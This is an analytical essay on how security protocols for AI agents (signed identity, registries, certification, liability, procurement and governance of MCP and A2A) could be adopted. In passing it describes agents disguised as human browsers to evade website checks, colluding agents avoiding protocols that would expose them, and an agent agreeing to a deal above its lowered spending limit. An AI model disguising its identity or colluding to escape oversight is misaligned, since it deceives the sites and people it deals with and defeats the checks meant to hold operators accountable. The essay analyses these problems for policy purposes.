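The maintainers of the official MCP and A2A toolkits could act fastest. If a toolkit signs messages and checks signatures by default, adoption takes almost no work. In the earlier model, reducing the burden of adoption from 3 to 0.5 lowers the critical mass from 30% to 5%.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that toolkits could also alert users when an agent connects to an unverified tool, as browsers warn about unencrypted websites. Such warnings may work less well for agents, because people often leave them to work unattended. A toolkit would probably have to turn the warning into a rule, such as never sending payment details to an unverified tool.

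Defaults don't affect old software, developers who write their own code, or developers who deliberately switch the feature off. They also only help once the feature exists, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the protocols' specifications still lack many critical security features. Some of these have to be added before any push for adoption.

### Free certificates and checks

Free certificates from issuers such as Let's Encrypt did a lot to spread HTTPS. Bucknall and colleagues propose a similar service for MCP servers, with free, automated scanning and certification. A non-profit organisation, a large company or a government could pay for it. But Reid and colleagues say nobody has built an equivalent of Let's Encrypt for agent identity, and no single party has the standing or funding to build one. They think a standards body with government money may be best placed to organise it, but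 none has taken on the job.

Certifying agents is also harder than certifying websites. Let's Encrypt only has to check that the applicant controls a web address, which a computer can do in seconds. A similar service could check that an operator controls a key and that the agent's software has no known flaws, but it couldn't check whether the agent will behave well. The check might not even show that the other party is an AI agent, since *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's verified identity.

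Free identities would also be convenient for an attacker who wants a thousand of them. Hadfield and colleagues address this with a proposal from a workshop of 25 people from AI companies, universities and regulators. It would work roughly like this:

1. An agent's owner registers it with an independent registry, which records the person or company legally responsible for it.
2. The registry gives the agent an identifier that works like a car's number plate. Other people can't read the owner's name from it, but they can ask the registry to trace the agent.
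3. Whoever deals with the agent decides how much to check. They can ignore its identity, confirm only that it has an identifier, or ask for details such as what its owner has authorised it to do.
4. A neutral third party can hold sensitive information and release it through a legal process if the agent causes harm.

Companies could start this system without a new law, because most of the necessary technical standards already exist. But it would depend on registries checking who their customers are. Attackers could exploit a registry that doesn't, much as scammers exploit careless phone companies.

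Registries also need a way to cancel stolen identities. Reid and colleagues say that without a central provider, nobody can reliably tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid, so existing systems make credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts 24 hours, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average. A shorter lifetime reduces the danger, but a long-running agent must then renew its credential more often, and it stops working if the registry is offline when a renewal is due.

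### Websites and payment networks that check agents

Favouring agents that sign their web requests is the most promising of the levers, because it rewards even the first agent to sign.

Many websites currently penalise AI agents for identifying themselves. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) compared how websites respond to the same software under different names. When the software identified itself as an AI agent without proof, it lost access to between a fifth and a quarter of the sites that had let it in as an ordinary browser. Anthropic's web-reading program got into most of those sites. Large companies own blocks of internet addresses that websites can recognise, while small developers and researchers usually don't.

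A small operator therefore does better by pretending to be a person. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), six explicitly imitated the Chrome browser. Seven published a stable name and a list of IP addresses that websites could use to recognise them, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Signatures would let small operators prove who they are without owning IP addresses, but these operators have little reason to sign unless websites treat signed agents better than disguised ones.

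Companies other than Cloudflare can also check signatures. According to *aCAPTCHA* (2026), Google's reCAPTCHA, which many websites use to keep out bots, can now recognise agents by the same signatures. It then uses their behaviour to distinguish, say, a personal assistant from a group of bots buying up tickets. Visa has added a way for shops to identify registered agents and link them to customers.

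Payment networks have more power than most websites because an agent can't buy much without them. They could require signed identity for purchases above a certain amount. But Hadfield and colleagues warn that if the rules are too strict, agents may turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity checks and no way to reverse a payment.

Websites also can't refuse an agent they fail to recognise, and some developers advertise agents that browse "like a human". If refusal is the only policy, its main effect may be that operators disguise their agents. Refusal also gives a lot of power to companies such as Cloudflare and Google, which could favour their own agents or those of their customers.

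### Government purchasing

Governments and large companies can make a safety protocol a condition of their contracts. A supplier that builds signed identity into its product to win a government contract has already paid for most of the engineering, so it can include the feature in the version it sells to everyone else. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that government agencies could require verification of the most important tool servers.

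The rule has to cover what agencies use, not just what they buy, or it could fail as the OSI requirement did. For example, it could bar an agency's agents from accepting unsigned instructions after a certain date.

NIST's voluntary guidance could help agencies write consistent contracts, but purchasing rules don't apply to people who download an agent and run it at home. Reid and colleagues note that consumers can approve an agent for themselves, while a company normally needs approval from its own risk and compliance staff.

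### Liability and insurance

Legislatures and courts can make operators pay for harm to people outside the network, which operators otherwise have little commercial reason to prevent. Suppose an operator's agent causes harm that costs outsiders 2 a year, and adopting the protocol would prevent that harm even if no one else adopts it. If the operator has to pay for the harm, adopting immediately saves it 2 a year. In the earlier model, this lowers the critical mass from 30% to 10%.

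*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three approaches. Ordinary liability makes whoever is at fault pay the victim. Governments could instead protect companies from lawsuits if the companies take precautions such as outside audits. Or governments could set up a fund that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. Legal protection might persuade more companies to adopt a protocol, but it leaves victims worse off if the protocol doesn't work. A fund pays victims quickly, but it gives operators little reason to improve unless those with safer agents pay less into it.

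Several companies may contribute to the same harm. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* favoured deciding in advance who is responsible for each stage, from setting up the model to deploying the agent. Each company could then estimate its own risk and choose precautions to match.

A victim still has to find out which agent did what. Srinivasan (2026) proposes that regulators require a record every time one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, what it was told, what it produced and which developer built it. Without a standard identity for agents, victims may be unable to trace these records to anyone. Liability therefore depends on signed identity, although it can also encourage its adoption.

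Insurers could offer lower premiums to operators that adopt a safety protocol. At first they would have to guess the right discount, because companies discover many agent failures internally and don't report them. Insurance and liability put little pressure on operators that are anonymous, bankrupt or in a country that won't cooperate.

### Laws with an end date for old versions

If the law sets a deadline, every operator knows that the others will have to switch too. This is especially useful for signed messages, because refusing unsigned ones becomes practical for receivers sooner.

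Regulators would have to choose the cutoff date carefully. If operators update a tenth of the remaining old agents each month, 28% of agents are still on the old version after one year and 8% after two. A one-year deadline would cut off many honest operators unless it also made them update faster. A later deadline would give attackers more time to exploit the old version.

Someone must also be able to exclude those who miss a deadline, as the FAA could when it required ADS-B. Protocol maintainers can drop old versions from their toolkits, and large platforms can stop accepting those versions. Governments can fine companies in their jurisdiction, but none can enforce a deadline across the whole internet.

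Laws can also lock in a poor design, which is a bigger danger for technology that changes every few months. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring a result instead of a particular protocol. For example, it could require banks to be able to identify a person legally responsible for any agent that opens an account, and let standards bodies update the method.

Europe may be a natural place to start. According to Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was the first governance framework to recognise the risks of interactions between agents.

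### Starting inside closed groups

A group of banks or the owner of an online marketplace can require every member to use a protocol without waiting for wider agreement. Members deal mostly with one another, so they benefit even if total adoption is low.

Reid and colleagues divide the rules for such a group into two parts. A contract sets out each member's obligations, who pays when something goes wrong, and how to settle disputes. Shared technology enforces a common message format, checks identities, and keeps records. Each company signs the record of its own agents' actions so it can't later change its account of what they did.

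Finance looks like a good candidate. In a 2025 trial organised by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. Financial companies are also getting involved in agent standards. Visa and Wells Fargo joined the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) in August, and the Royal Bank of Canada followed by October.

But agents outside the contract may still become part of a closed group's system. An agent in the group may follow a link to the open internet, or a customer may use an AI browser to talk to a bank's agent. Groups can also adopt incompatible rules, which would make the groups harder to merge later. They should use the same basic identity format from the start, even if they disagree about everything else.

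### Who controls the protocols

Many of these measures depend on the organisations that write the protocols. Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and A2A joined on 27 August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October that it had 305 members, but its eight platinum members have most of the power: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bucknall and colleagues explain that each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The gold members share a single seat on the board, and silver and associate members have none.

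The charter allows no more than eight platinum members, so a ninth company can't buy a platinum membership. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, including any increase in that limit. Bucknall and colleagues found neither the limit nor the veto in two similar Linux Foundation organisations.

Control of MCP itself is even more concentrated. Two lead maintainers have the final say over its direction, and they hold their positions for life. Six core maintainers below them make technical decisions. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to how the project is run, and the wider community cannot remove them.

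The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which oversees most internet protocols, works very differently. Anyone can take part, and working groups decide by rough consensus instead of formal votes. A committee of ten randomly chosen contributors appoints many of the leaders, most of whom serve two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, another randomly chosen committee can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority.

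The IETF is less open in practice. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32–42% of draft standards between 2010 and 2019. Openness also doesn't guarantee adoption, as the slow spread of HTTPS showed.

### Fast decisions and unaccountable ones

A small group can impose security quickly. MCP's lead maintainers could require signed tools in the next version without first persuading hundreds of members. The eight platinum members could then build the requirement into their own products, and many smaller developers would probably follow to keep their customers. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power may be helpful, or even necessary, for making MCP secure.

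But the same people could block a security feature that costs their employers money or helps a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that anyone has abused this power, but they worry that nobody outside the group could do much about it. Unhappy developers could in theory copy MCP's code and start a rival project, but most of the companies that might support it already back MCP. And people who never write code for MCP may still suffer if an agent that uses it loses their money.

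Speed and accountability seem to be only partly in conflict here. Lead maintainers could still make quick technical decisions if the core maintainers could remove them by a large majority vote, as they can at PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. The foundation could also give seats to organisations that use agents but don't sell them. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after software for running large online services, already has a separate board for such users. The foundation could make either change without copying the IETF.

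The maintainers decide what the MCP specification requires, but developers can ignore parts of it. If a compulsory feature breaks too many tools, people might stay on the old version. Even if the maintainers decide quickly, adoption will still depend on good toolkits and a realistic end date for the old version.

### Two sets of proposals

In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, brought together 40 experts in Paris to discuss how to govern systems of many agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises the five areas for action that came out of it:

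- **Identify:** give agents standard IDs and keep registries of models.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other agents, including hostile ones.
- **Monitor:** watch running systems and contain problems automatically.
- **Report:** share incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

Of the five proposals, incentives are the most likely to spread a protocol, since the other four mostly describe what should exist. IDs and incident reports depend heavily on how many operators take part. A company can do some of the testing and monitoring alone, so those could start sooner. The proposals don't say who should do each job, which was one of the questions at a follow-up seminar in September.

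Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government, published in August, is more specific about who can act. For each kind of failure, it separates what an operator can do alone from what needs a contract, a shared platform or public infrastructure. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, but it does identify jobs that nobody currently does on the open internet:

- issuing agent identities that people widely trust
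- running reputation systems that one person with many agents can't manipulate
- stopping or reversing a failure that spreads across several platforms
- noticing when a group of agents is gaining unusual power

Reid and colleagues argue that these systems are cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents are in use, which fits the history of internet security. But building early means choosing what to build before anyone knows which problems will matter most, and reputation systems in particular still seem immature. Identity is the safer place to start, because reputation, liability and incident reporting all depend on it.

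### Relying on unilateral safeguards instead

Because universal adoption is hard to achieve, operators could concentrate on protecting their own agents. They could treat every other agent as hostile, limit their own agents' tools and spending, and require a person to approve large decisions. These measures work from the first day, even against attackers who would never adopt a safety protocol.

Some failures that look like coordination problems can also be solved by one party alone. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer whose agent may spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new one. A marketplace could help by giving both sides time to cancel, but the buyer could have prevented the problem alone by having its agent check the limit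 again before agreeing.

However, a tightly restricted agent is less useful. For example, it may be unable to negotiate a group booking with an agent it has never met.

Safeguards that operators adopt on their own can also make shared protocols harder to spread, as better sensors did for car-to-car radio. If an operator's safeguards already prevent half the harm that a protocol would prevent, the protocol's benefit in the earlier model falls from 10 to 5 and the critical mass rises from 30% to 60%. A protocol therefore has to address problems that these safeguards can't solve, though this isn't a reason to avoid good safeguards.

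Hammond and colleagues identify miscoordination, conflict and collusion as failures that arise between agents. Caution alone doesn't fix miscoordination, because two careful agents without a shared rule may wait for each other forever.

Agents can also cause harm together when each one does what its owner wants. Reid and colleagues give the example of shopping agents that all watch the same few suppliers. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, thousands of agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price in response to the demand, the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, and the cycle repeats. No sandbox or spending limit would prevent this, because every purchase is within the rules. Automated trading contributed to something similar in 2010, when US shares briefly lost roughly $1 trillion in value.

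These examples show that unilateral safeguards aren't enough, but not that every agent has to adopt a protocol. A stock exchange can pause trading for everyone because all orders pass through it, and an online marketplace could do the same. A marketplace is also better placed to catch collusion, since colluding agents are unlikely to adopt a protocol that would expose them. But the open internet has no central operator. Reid and colleagues say that no standards body has brought platforms together to agree on how to stop a failure that spreads between them, and it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it shut something down to help.
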